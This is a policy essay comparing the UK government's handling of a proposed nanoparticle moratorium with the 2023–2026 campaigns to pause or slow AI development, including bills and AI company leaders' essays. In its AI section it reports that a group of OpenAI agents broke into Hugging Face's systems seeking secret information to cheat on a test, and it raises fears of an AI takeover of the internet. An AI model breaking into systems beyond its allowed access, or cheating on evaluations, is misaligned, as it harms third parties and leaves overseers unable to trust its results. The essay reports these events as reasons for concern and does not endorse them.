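The government replied to the academies' report in February 2005, when Lord Sainsbury opened a nanotechnology exhibition at the Science Museum in London. Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield who worked on nanotechnology, was in the audience. He had heard that the government would accept the report more or less in full, but in *UK misses chance to defuse nanotox*, Jones (2005) described the response as "warm words and promises of more reviews and more committees".

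Greenpeace's chief scientist, Doug Parr, asked whether the government would commit to new regulation after the reviews. Sainsbury said he would change the rules if officials found gaps, but that they would have to establish very carefully whether any existed, although the academies had already told him that one did.

Thomas then said that the academies had rejected a moratorium because they expected quick action on regulation, and asked what the government would do about products already on sale now that it was offering more reviews. By Jones's account, Sainsbury answered that people were already exposed to natural nanoparticles, that society would "grind to a complete halt if we stopped everything", and that existing guidelines and consumer rules were adequate. Thomas had not asked him to stop everything. Sainsbury didn't dispute Thomas's account of the academies' reasons, though "quick"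 was Thomas's word and went a little beyond what they had written.

Thomas also asked how the technology might affect poor and disabled people and who would control it. Sainsbury replied that there was no point in studying its social effects because nobody knew how people would use it. This difficulty of predicting a technology's effects early on is the first half of the Collingridge dilemma.

The academies had asked for a research centre on the toxicity of nanoparticles, costing £5–6 million a year for ten years. The government refused and instead set up a group of officials to coordinate research, with no new money. In his longer analysis on Soft Machines, *Nanotechnology uncertainties and (missed) opportunities*, Jones doubted that this group could tell the research councils to set money aside. He also counted nine advisory committees that would share responsibility for health and environmental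 risks. Officials would not treat nanoparticles as new chemicals, and he suspected this was partly because the European Union was already negotiating a replacement for the existing chemicals rules.

The disappointment went well beyond campaigners. According to *Britain balks at funding safety research* (Peplow, 2005), the Royal Society warned that the government had to pay for the research behind regulation if it wanted people to trust the technology. The *Financial Times* argued that good regulation could give an industry a competitive advantage, and feared that Britain was losing momentum. Jones ended up agreeing with Thomas more than he had expected.

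### Waiting for evidence that few people were collecting

In October 2006 the academies told the government's advisers that Britain, recognised as a leader in 2004, had since lost its lead. Several regulators had published reviews of their rules, and the government had paid for public discussions and pledged £4 million for research on measuring nanoparticles. But the regulators had concluded that they couldn't tell whether their rules were adequate until gaps in knowledge were filled, and there was little money to fill them.

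The government had supported a precautionary approach to releases of free nanoparticles in 2005, but officials reviewing environmental law found that they could not prohibit such releases without evidence of harm. With no legal means of applying precaution, the government relied on companies to hold back voluntarily. A public inquiry run with the Environment Agency had recommended the same halt on clean-up uses as the academies, but neither recommendation changed the law.

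A European scientific committee, for example, had asked manufacturers for safety data on the very fine zinc oxide used in sunscreens. The Royal Society and its partner academy reported that, more than three years later, the manufacturers had apparently still not supplied the data, although the sunscreens were in wide use. The manufacturers had little reason to hurry because they could keep selling while the committee waited.

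Two official reviews came to similar conclusions. In March 2007 the Council for Science and Technology, the government's senior advisory body on science, found reasonable progress on several commitments but far too little research on toxicity. By the council's count, the government had spent about £600,000 a year on the health and environmental effects of nanomaterials over the previous five years, roughly a tenth of what the academies' centre would have cost.

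In November 2008 the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, a standing body of independent experts, again considered and rejected a halt. It had found no evidence that nanomaterials had harmed people or the environment, and thought they were too varied for a general ban or moratorium to make sense. But it warned that the lack of evidence might only mean that nobody had looked, and that companies were inventing materials much faster than regulators could test them. One expert told the Science Media Centre that progress since 2004 had been "both slow and disjointed".

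The Commission also wanted to require companies to report what they were making. The government's voluntary reporting scheme had attracted about a dozen submissions in two years.

By the fifth anniversary of the 2004 report, even people in the industry were fed up. One anonymous contributor to the Responsible Nano Forum's collection listed eight reports, reviews and consultations that people in British nanotechnology had already read or contributed to, and noted that the government was now asking for help with yet another strategy. Greenpeace's David Santillo went through the recommendations one by one and wrote "IF ONLY" beside both the safety assessment of ingredients and the labelling of products. Andrew Maynard, a specialist in nanotechnology risks at the Woodrow Wilson Center in Washington, thought the academies could have republished their report unchanged.

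### The European rules

Most of the binding rules eventually came from the European Union. The table follows five of the academies' main recommendations.

| Recommendation, 2004 | Government's answer, 2005 | Position in 2006 | What came later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A research centre on toxicity | Refused; a coordinating group instead | Many research priorities unfunded | Still no centre in 2009 |
| Treat nanoparticles as new chemicals | No change; extra tests case by case | Only for substances not already on the EU's list | EU required data specific to nanoforms from January 2020 |
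| Full safety assessment before use in products | Existing consumer rules adequate | Zinc oxide data still missing | EU rules for cosmetics from 2013 and new foods from 2018 |
| Name nanoparticles on ingredient lists | A promise to look into it | No progress | EU labels on cosmetics from July 2013 and food from December 2014 |
| Prohibit free nanoparticles in clean-up work | Support for precaution in principle | No power to prohibit without evidence of harm | In use at 45 sites worldwide by 2009 |

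The cosmetics rules, which EU governments adopted in 2009, came closest to what the academies had wanted. From 2013, companies needed specific approval to use a nanomaterial as a sunscreen filter, colouring or preservative. For most other uses, they had to notify the European Commission six months before sale. The word "nano" in brackets began to appear on ingredient lists.

The EU took much longer to change its general chemicals law, REACH. The law came into force in 2007 with no special provision for nanomaterials, so a company could register a nanoparticle using test results from the coarse form of the same chemical. The EU closed that gap in January 2020, more than 15 years after the academies had pointed it out.

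REACH still applies only to chemicals that a company makes or imports in quantities of at least a tonne a year. The academies had suggested reconsidering this threshold because nanoparticles may do more harm than the same weight of larger particles. If harm depended only on surface area, 0.9 tonnes of 10-nanometre particles would be as harmful as 90 tonnes of one-micrometre particles, but would not have to be registered. Other properties also affect toxicity, so this comparison overstates the problem for some materials and may understate it for others.

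### Did the rejection cause the delay?

Seaton gave the best argument that the academies' report calmed the controversy, although he thought this a good outcome. He recalled that in 2004 Prince Charles had taken up the subject, campaigners were raising one hazard after another, and both sides seemed to be preparing for a fight like the one over genetically modified crops. Then the academies published their report, the government welcomed it and set up committees, and "technological and commercial development proceeded apace". If he is right, the report also removed the pressure that might have made ministers act on the academies' advice.

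But Sainsbury had said before the academies started work that existing regulation was adequate. He would almost certainly have refused a moratorium even if they had recommended one, so their rejection of it can't explain his reluctance, though it did give him a respectable reason to ignore the idea.

The delay also has other explanations. European law governed chemicals and cosmetics, so Britain could not have rewritten most of the rules alone. Scientists also lacked basic tools. In 2003 an American official said there were five to ten methods of measuring particle size, whose results could differ by a factor of two. It is hard to write a rule about particles below 100 nanometres if one laboratory measures a particle at 80 and another measures the same particle at 160. Seaton himself thought his colleagues had asked for too much money, because he considered a theoretical risk from nanoparticles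 less important than pandemics, brain disease and air pollution.

These points excuse the government's record on chemical regulation much better than its record on research. It could have funded the toxicity centre without EU approval, and the centre was supposed to develop the missing measurement methods. Seaton's objection about priorities is fair, but in that case the government should have said that the risk didn't justify the expense. Instead, it said it agreed that research was needed and then funded little of it.

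A halt on sales would have given companies a reason to produce safety data quickly, since each month without it would have cost them money. The case of zinc oxide fits this, because the EU's scientific advisers only had enough information to judge it in 2012, after governments had adopted rules requiring approval. They concluded that zinc oxide nanoparticles were safe in skin creams but not in sprays that people might inhale. The new rules may not have been the only reason the data arrived, since testing methods had also improved.

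The safety assessment before use that the academies recommended would have given companies the same incentive, without restricting laboratories or products that posed no exposure. So the long delay is a stronger argument against the government's decision to drop the conditions than against the academies' decision to reject the moratorium. The academies can reasonably be criticised, though, for giving up the halt before the government had committed itself to the alternative, and for setting no date by which they would reconsider. In 2006 they complained at length that the government had not met their conditions, but in their summary of what should happen next they asked for money, a research centre and more independent scientists, and did not return to the moratorium.

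A moratorium would have had drawbacks too. It would have kept sunscreens that turned out to be safe off the market for years, although people could have used the older, whiter creams. Proposing one might also have failed politically and led to the rejection of the milder recommendations. Maynard was frustrated by the lack of progress, but he could not imagine that so much safety work would have happened without the academies' report. Part of the report's influence came from its reputation for moderation.

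### Have the feared harms appeared?

By 2009 several specialists, including Maynard and Seaton, could say that nobody was known to have been harmed by nanotechnology. That became less certain within weeks, when doctors in Beijing reported that seven women had developed severe lung disease after spraying a plastic coating in a badly ventilated factory, and that two had died. The doctors found nanoparticles in the women's lungs. Critics pointed out that the women had also breathed other chemicals, so the case doesn't establish that the nanoparticles were to blame.

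The fear about sunscreens has mostly not come true. ETC had cited a 1997 experiment in which titanium dioxide from sunscreens damaged the DNA of human cells in a dish. Manufacturers learned to coat the particles to prevent such reactions, as ETC acknowledged. The EU's advisers later accepted titanium dioxide nanoparticles in creams for healthy skin but, as with zinc oxide, not in sprays.

Food companies used titanium dioxide as a whitener for decades, and a large share of the particles in the food-grade powder are nanoparticles. In 2021 the European Food Safety Authority concluded that it could no longer consider the additive safe, because it couldn't rule out damage to DNA. The EU banned it in food the following year. British advisers reviewed the same evidence and disagreed, and the additive stayed on sale in Britain. The EU had acted without proof of harm, roughly as ETC had asked governments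 to do 20 years earlier.

The comparison with asbestos has held up best. Seaton had raised the question about nanotubes in the academies' report, and Ken Donaldson's group in Edinburgh investigated it. In 2008 they and their colleagues reported that long nanotubes injected into the abdomens of mice caused early damage like that from long asbestos fibres, while short or tangled ones did not. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans and said it lacked the evidence to classify the rest. In 2022 the EU's chemical risk assessors went further and recommended treating certain long, rigid nanotubes as presumed human carcinogens.

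These findings concern hazard; nobody has yet linked a human cancer to nanotubes. Exposure has probably been low, since most nanotubes end up fixed inside other materials. But asbestos diseases often take 20 to 40 years to appear, and factories began making nanotubes by the tonne only in the early 2000s, so the absence of cases is still weak evidence of safety. Seaton thought the mention of asbestos had done some good by alerting people who worked with nanotubes and allowing regulators to advise them on precautions. In 2009 he suggested a sign for the factories reading "Caution – asbestos-like materials in use."

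The Edinburgh result also bears on which of ETC's two proposals was better. The researchers learned about the danger from laboratory experiments, not from observing customers. The 2002 moratorium, on commercial production of new materials, would have allowed those experiments, while the 2003 version would have stopped them until scientists and governments had agreed on how to do them safely.

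## What happened to the proposal to pause AI after it was first dismissed?

The call to pause AI failed in 2023, but people kept reviving it in different forms, unlike the call for a moratorium on nanoparticles, which never spread far beyond the campaigners who made it. By September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies wanted slower development, and legislators in Washington and London had introduced bills to ban superintelligence. These are different proposals, and some of the best-known supporters of a slowdown still reject a halt.

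### The six-month pause

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every major developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. Work on existing and smaller models could continue.

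The signatories pointed out that society had paused other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as human cloning and gain-of-function research. Their proposal was more specific than most of the climate engineering moratoria that Herzog and Parson studied, because it included an activity, a minimum length and a use for the time. Its weak point was the threshold, which covered systems more powerful than GPT-4. The institute suggested computing power as a rough measure, but OpenAI had not published how much it used to train GPT-4, so other developers couldn't be sure which of their systems would exceed the threshold.

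Fortune (2023) reported that the letter initially had more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Stability AI chief executive Emad Mostaque. The total later passed 30,000. AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not.

Critics objected for incompatible reasons. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause. Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to stop would solve anything, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, called the letter virtue signalling. Timnit Gebru, who studies the social effects of AI, and others complained that it promoted a science-fiction scenario and neglected harms AI was already causing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought six months was far too short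 and wanted an indefinite halt.

No government imposed the moratorium. On 29 March, the day many newspapers reported the letter, the British government published a plan for "pro-innovation" regulation that relied on existing regulators. In July seven American companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, and in October President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. Britain held the first international AI safety summit in November. These measures resemble the letter's milder requests, which were for audits and more government oversight.

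The laboratories continued to develop AI. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, a rival to GPT-4, and in July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, four months after signing the letter that called for a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. OpenAI may have met part of the letter's demand for a while, but it did so for its own reasons and without outside verification.

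The company heads also thought the danger was real. In May 2023 Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, organised by another nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They disagreed with the letter about whether a pause would reduce that risk.

### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The institute has since counted 71,390 signatures. The first signatories were a much more unusual mix than in 2023 and included Prince Harry, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry,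 Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

The 2025 statement proposed less than the 2023 letter. The letter would have stopped work that companies were doing or about to do, whereas the statement concerned something that nobody had built and left every existing product alone. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, stressed in its release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, that AI tools could still help to solve major problems. The narrower scope removes much of the objection about lost benefits, but it also replaces a roughly measurable limit with one that developers can't identify in advance.

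The statement's exit conditions were much stricter than the letter's. The letter called for a pause of at least six months, while the statement set no date. It is still a conditional moratorium rather than a ban, despite the word "prohibition" and Bloomberg's headline. Whether anyone could meet the conditions depends on how much agreement counts as a "broad" consensus. Hinton and LeCun disagree even about how far away superintelligence is, so agreement that it is safe could take decades.

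The condition about public support comes from the argument about consent. It would keep the prohibition in place even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, as long as most people still didn't want it. The statement didn't say who would impose the prohibition, who would judge whether the conditions had been met, or what would happen in other countries. The organisers had a reasonable excuse for these omissions, since they wanted to show how many prominent people opposed a rush to superintelligence, and a detailed treaty would have attracted fewer signatures.

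Between 2023 and 2025, the proposal's wording and the coalition behind it changed more than the official response did. When Lord Hunt raised a moratorium in the Lords in January 2026, he met the familiar objections about enforcement and rivals.

### The company heads change their minds about speed

Amodei had been one of the clearest opponents of a pause. In his early 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that if companies in democratic countries stopped or even slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going. He had also said in an interview that a pause was not possible, partly because he faced "many trillions of dollars of capital" when he proposed even slight restraint.

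On 12 September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower AI progress. He gave two reasons. First, since about that summer, AI had been advancing drastically faster because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, in July a group of OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said the agents were looking for secret information that would let them cheat in a test, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the whole internet.

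His plan had three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts would have access like that of employees, so that they could check a company's safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- **Coordination between companies in democratic countries.** They would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- **Coordination with authoritarian governments,** as far as this was possible and anyone could verify it.

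He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He also thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks in any serious way. Studying them to learn about the dangers of later systems would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology, but researchers could learn a great deal from current models.

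This is a good argument about technical research, and it is consistent with Bostrom's view that safety work is most productive when researchers have an advanced system to study. But the 2023 signatories also wanted time to write rules and set up independent auditing, which did not require dangerous models. Anthropic was only beginning to arrange embedded evaluators in September 2026, so three years of preparation might have been useful.

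The distinction between pacing and halting is also less clear than it sounds. Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, which is two to four times the six-month minimum delay in the 2023 letter. Suppose that level is 12 months away at the present pace. A six-month halt would delay it until month 18. To gain a year, companies would have to work at half speed throughout, and to gain two years, at a third of the present speed. If the critical level is six months away, gaining one year would also mean working at a third of the present speed. These figures assume steady progress. If AI is speeding up its own development, as Amodei thinks it is, companies would probably have to slow down more sharply.

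A slowdown has advantages over a halt, since customers keep getting better products and researchers get newer systems to study. But researchers could study today's models during a halt too, so Amodei's argument about their scientific value supports either way of gaining time. He rejects a halt mainly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first.

The other company heads responded within hours. ABC News reported that Altman committed OpenAI to embedded evaluators and that Musk wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis also agreed that development should slow down (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). He had offered at Davos to back a pause if others did, and now his main American rivals were at least saying similar things. But Altman's commitment was to evaluators, who can check whether a company keeps to a limit but don't set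 one.

American antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between competitors, was a real obstacle to going further. Companies that agreed to slow down together might break the law, and any company that slowed down alone might lose customers. Amodei suggested that the government might issue waivers.

Some of the pressure came from employees. *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, had left the industry a few days earlier and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". More than 1,000 AI workers had petitioned the US government. Joe Benton, who had worked on safety at Anthropic, wrote that many safety researchers felt their companies were trapped in a race where anyone who stopped would only make room for someone less careful.

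In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition made AI more dangerous, but asked why the industry should regulate itself. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public, so it could benefit from rules that kept every company in its current position. This is a good reason not to let Amodei choose the speed, but a weaker reason to reject a slowdown, since the leading company also gives up the most sales by slowing down, and a public body could set the limits.

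### The reply from Washington

The next day, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said Congress should resist "imposing some sort of emergency moratorium" (quoted in Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). Amodei had not asked for a moratorium, though Johnson may have been thinking of others who had. Five days earlier, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) had reported on American and British bills.

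On 15 September Johnson said he opposed a moratorium because it would make America lose its "edge to China", with serious consequences for national security, and because the companies could regulate themselves. "If they want to slow it down, they should," he added, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

These two claims are hard to reconcile. If slowing down would give China the lead, it would do so whether the companies or Congress decided on it. A defender of Johnson could answer that companies can speed up again in a week if China catches up, whereas Congress might take months to repeal a law. That is a sensible argument for flexibility, but it also means a voluntary slowdown would end as soon as competition became intense, which is when Amodei thinks slowing down matters most.

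According to Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, David Sacks, who had designed the Trump administration's hands-off AI policy, told the companies to go ahead and stop pretending they needed anyone's permission. His response ignored the antitrust problem. Saunders noted that Congress already had a draft of the antitrust bill the companies wanted, but House leaders scheduled a vote on who pays for data centres' electricity supply instead. Trump rejected a slowdown, citing Chinese competition.

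McDaniel (2026) reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that other legislators had become more willing to regulate AI, though not quickly. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus on what to do.

On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the accord is not about superintelligence in the sense the 2025 signatories meant. The commitments are voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), the commitments include internal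 controls, independent audits and supervision by company boards, and the White House was considering making them binding.

Within three weeks of the call for a slowdown, the administration had accepted a version of the proposed checks on companies but rejected the slowdown they were meant to verify.

### Bills to ban superintelligence

On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the Associated Press' *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), the bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and, separately, pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system. Some violations could lead to 20 years in prison.

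The bill defines a system as superintelligent if it exceeds human cognitive ability or is capable of planning and carrying out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The second criterion is closer to what worries most supporters of a ban, and evaluators could test for at least some of the necessary skills. The cognitive ability criterion is harder to apply, because AI already exceeds human ability at many tasks, and a court would have to decide how many are enough.

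A person could support one of the three measures and oppose the others. The permanent ban goes beyond the 2025 statement, whose signatories would allow superintelligence if scientists and the public accepted it. The pause would end when officials met its exit condition, though they could prolong it by acting slowly, as the Trump administration did with its gain-of-function policy. The approval requirement could last indefinitely but would allow anything that passed.

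Several employees of AI companies supported the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who was not speaking for his employer. The bill had little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it after the next one convenes in January 2027.

Alex Sobel's British bill is a simpler ban. Sobel, a backbencher, introduced it as a private member's bill without government backing, and such bills rarely become law if ministers oppose them, as they did here. Narayan, the AI minister, looked for a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism". Like the US bioethics commission's middle way on synthetic biology, this position sounds moderate partly because of the alternatives it is compared with. Someone who wants both new medicines from AI and a moratorium on superintelligence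 fits neither label, and might consider a moratorium the middle ground.

### Anthropic's bill and the speed limit

In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite a part that would have overridden some state laws.

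The requirement to go to court puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas Sanders and Casar would put it on developers. It protects companies from a government that wants to punish them for political reasons, which is a legitimate concern. But in its October review, METR doubted that Anthropic's own methods would detect a higher risk from misalignment, and a government lawyer would presumably have worse evidence than the company. The word "imminent" makes the danger even harder to prove in court, since one that is a year away might not qualify even if it would take a year to fix.

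In November, Amodei outlined a more demanding law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", and pacing of the most advanced AI. The speed limits went beyond his September request that governments make other companies match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic was already applying a 14-day version of the speed limit to itself.

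Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", although he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. His speed limit nevertheless has something in common with a moratorium, because a law that forbade AI systems from designing their successors without people in charge would halt a defined activity while everything else continued.

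Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported on 1 December that the plan had been poorly received outside Anthropic. But the politics were changing, as Democrats had won both houses of Congress in the November elections. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the free-market Cato Institute, expected the new members to want strict rules but to settle for lighter ones because of the threat of a presidential veto. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of both houses, so a halt would need many Republican votes unless Trump changed his mind.

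### A halt, a slowdown and a licence

News reports often treat these proposals as stages of a single campaign, but they restrict different things.

| Proposal | Kind of measure | What it would restrict | When the restriction would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Halt | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months |
| Statement, October 2025 | Halt | Developing superintelligence | After scientific consensus and public support |
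| Amodei's plan, September 2026 | Slowdown | The rate at which AI improves | No fixed date |
| Sobel's bill, September 2026 | Ban | Developing, deploying or operating superintelligence | Never |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, September 2026 | Ban, halt and licensing | Superintelligence, advanced development, and deployment without approval | Never for the ban; after new federal rules for the halt |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary oversight | Nothing directly | Not applicable |
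| Anthropic's leaked bill, October 2026 | Blocking of single models | Models that a court finds imminently catastrophic | Case by case |

Requiring a license before deployment need not slow development. If regulators take three months to approve each model, customers wait three months, but the company can use the unapproved model in its own laboratory to build the next one. Licensing would therefore do little about recursive self-improvement, which happens before anyone outside the company sees a product. Slowing development would deal with self-improvement but not with a dangerous model already on sale, so someone worried about both would need both measures.

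Counting supporters can be misleading, as Musk's case shows. He signed the call for a halt in 2023, started a competing company a few months later, and endorsed the slowdown in 2026. He may have believed throughout that everyone should slow down together and that he should race if they didn't. Many company heads seem to hold this view, so their signatures are weak evidence of what they will do alone.

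### What the polls asked

Polls have found majorities for restricting AI since 2023, but their size depends a lot on the question. On 3 April 2023 the polling company YouGov told about 20,800 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter because they feared "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether they would support "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", and 69% said yes and 13% said no. YouGov mentioned experts who supported a pause but none who opposed it, and it didn't specify which kinds of AI development would be paused.

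Later that month the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed about 2,400 American adults about a pause, using different wording, and found 51% in favour and 25% against, while about a fifth chose a neutral answer. A majority still supported a pause, but opposition had nearly doubled within weeks, most likely because of how the pollsters asked.

The Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults in the week before 6 October 2025. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not exist until developers had proved it safe and controllable, or should never exist. Only 5% supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by thezvi, reported this as 64% agreement with the statement. That is roughly fair, but the figure combines people who want a conditional moratorium with people who want a permanent ban.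 The poll's condition was also proof of safety, while the statement's conditions were scientific consensus and public support. The institute that ran the poll was also behind the statement.

Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports a late 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans thought the country should establish safety guardrails for AI systems and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. Sanders and Amodei could both claim to represent the 91%, since a ban and an audit are both guardrails. The trust result is more informative because it counts against Johnson's proposal that the companies regulate themselves. None of these polls included a choice between a halt, a slowdown and licensing, or information about the possible drawbacks of each.

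### Which objections have lasted

Opponents of a pause have dropped some of their reasons since 2023 and kept others.

| Objection in 2023 | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI is too weak for a pause to be useful | Amodei thinks this was right in 2023 and is no longer true |
| The danger is science fiction | Harder to defend after the Hugging Face break-in |
| Asking one group to pause achieves nothing | Weaker for American companies, whose heads now say they want a slower pace; still used about China |
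| Nobody could check compliance | Weaker for companies that accept embedded evaluators; unresolved between countries |
| The line is unclear | Still used, especially against the Sanders and Casar bill |
| China would take the lead | The main objection, used by Trump, Johnson and Amodei |
| People would lose the benefits | Still used, but weaker against a halt limited to superintelligence |

The objection that AI was too weak could only justify postponing a pause. People who accepted it in 2023 should have had a date or warning sign in mind for reconsidering, but few published one. Amodei reconsidered when the evidence changed, which suggests that he had opposed a slowdown on its merits. Johnson did not call the danger imaginary, and Saunders reports him saying that the companies had a responsibility to make AI safe. So by September 2026, Johnson and Amodei disagreed less about the risk than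 about whether government should do anything to slow the companies down.

The argument about China has survived because it doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is. Coming second is more alarming if the technology is more powerful. But the argument has become easier to test. One expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) said a slowdown might be harder to agree on than the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow. Johnson himself expected Trump and Xi Jinping to discuss AI when they met in Washington that month, and thought they should "make commitments to one another", although he rejected an international agency. During Xi's visit, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline doesn't slow AI development, and China may well refuse to go further, but American officials could find out by proposing a slowdown that both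 countries could verify.

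## Does early dismissal shape later policy?

Early dismissal of a proposed halt shapes later policy if that policy would have been different had officials properly considered the halt, whether or not they then adopted it. Researchers can't observe both a dismissed halt and a properly considered one for the same technology, so they have to compare different technologies, which can easily mislead them.

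Officials are more likely to dismiss a proposed halt early when a technology looks safe, and they would probably regulate such a technology lightly anyway. In an invented example, 80 technologies look safe and 20 look dangerous. Governments eventually adopt strict rules for 10% of the safe-looking technologies and 60% of the dangerous-looking ones, whether or not they dismissed a halt early.

| Technologies | Halt dismissed early | Of these, strict rules later | Halt properly considered | Of these, strict rules later |
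|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 that look safe | 70 | 7 | 10 | 1 |
| 20 that look dangerous | 10 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| All 100 | 80 | 13 (16%) | 20 | 7 (35%) |

Strict rules are twice as common where officials considered a halt, even though dismissal had no effect. Comparing harm is misleading in the opposite direction. If officials dismiss halts for technologies that look safe, and most of those technologies are safe, early dismissal will be followed by less harm and seem wise. A researcher could compare only technologies that looked equally dangerous at the time, but the best record of how dangerous they looked often comes from the officials who dismissed the halt.

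Because there are few good comparisons, it helps to check separately each way that dismissal could affect later policy. Three would weaken later rules, and one would strengthen them.

| Route | Effect on later rules | Evidence that it happens | Evidence that early dismissal causes it | Best counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later reviews leave out the halt | Weaker | Weak | Very weak | The AI pause, which supporters kept reviving |
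| The milder measures promised instead lose urgency | Weaker | Good for two technologies | Weak | The 2025 US halt on gain-of-function research, during which officials missed their deadline for new rules |
| Entrenchment makes stopping more expensive | Weaker | Moderate | Weak | Titanium dioxide in food, which the EU banned after decades of use |
| The rejected demand makes moderate ones look reasonable | Stronger | Moderate for disruptive protest, weak for radical demands | Very weak | German climate protests, which brought moderate activists no lasting gain |

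Much of this evidence comes from nuclear diplomacy, chemical pollution and climate protest, so it may not apply to emerging technologies. People had strong opinions about climate change before protesters began blocking roads, whereas few people have heard of most new technologies when officials first discuss them.

### Whether later reviews leave out the halt

The Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues rejected a moratorium on synthetic biology in 2010, writing in its covering letter to President Obama that it had found no reason for one "at this time". It also asked the government to keep reviewing the field, so a moratorium was still formally possible.

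People who follow up on a report tend to check whether anyone carried out its recommendations. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, did this with a public scorecard of the commission's 18 recommendations. The commission had not recommended a moratorium, so the scorecard did not include one. The scorecard was useful, but it could not show whether the reasons for rejecting a moratorium still held.

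Later reviewers may also start from a different question. In 2022 Congress asked the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology to recommend ways to advance American leadership in the field. The commission opens its plan (NSCEB 2026) by announcing "a new industrial revolution". Advisers with that task have little reason to ask whether any work in the field should stop. But Congress set the task 12 years after the bioethics commission's decision, and concern about national security is a more likely explanation for its wording than the 2010 report.

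Several ideas that were rejected or left out of early debates were taken up later. Britain's academies rejected a moratorium on nanomaterials, but the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution considered one four years later. Asilomar's organisers left out the ethics of altering human genes, which returned to debate when the first gene-edited babies were born.

An older example is the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946. Under the plan, countries would have handed nuclear technology over to an international body that controlled the raw materials and had a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which discuss the plan.

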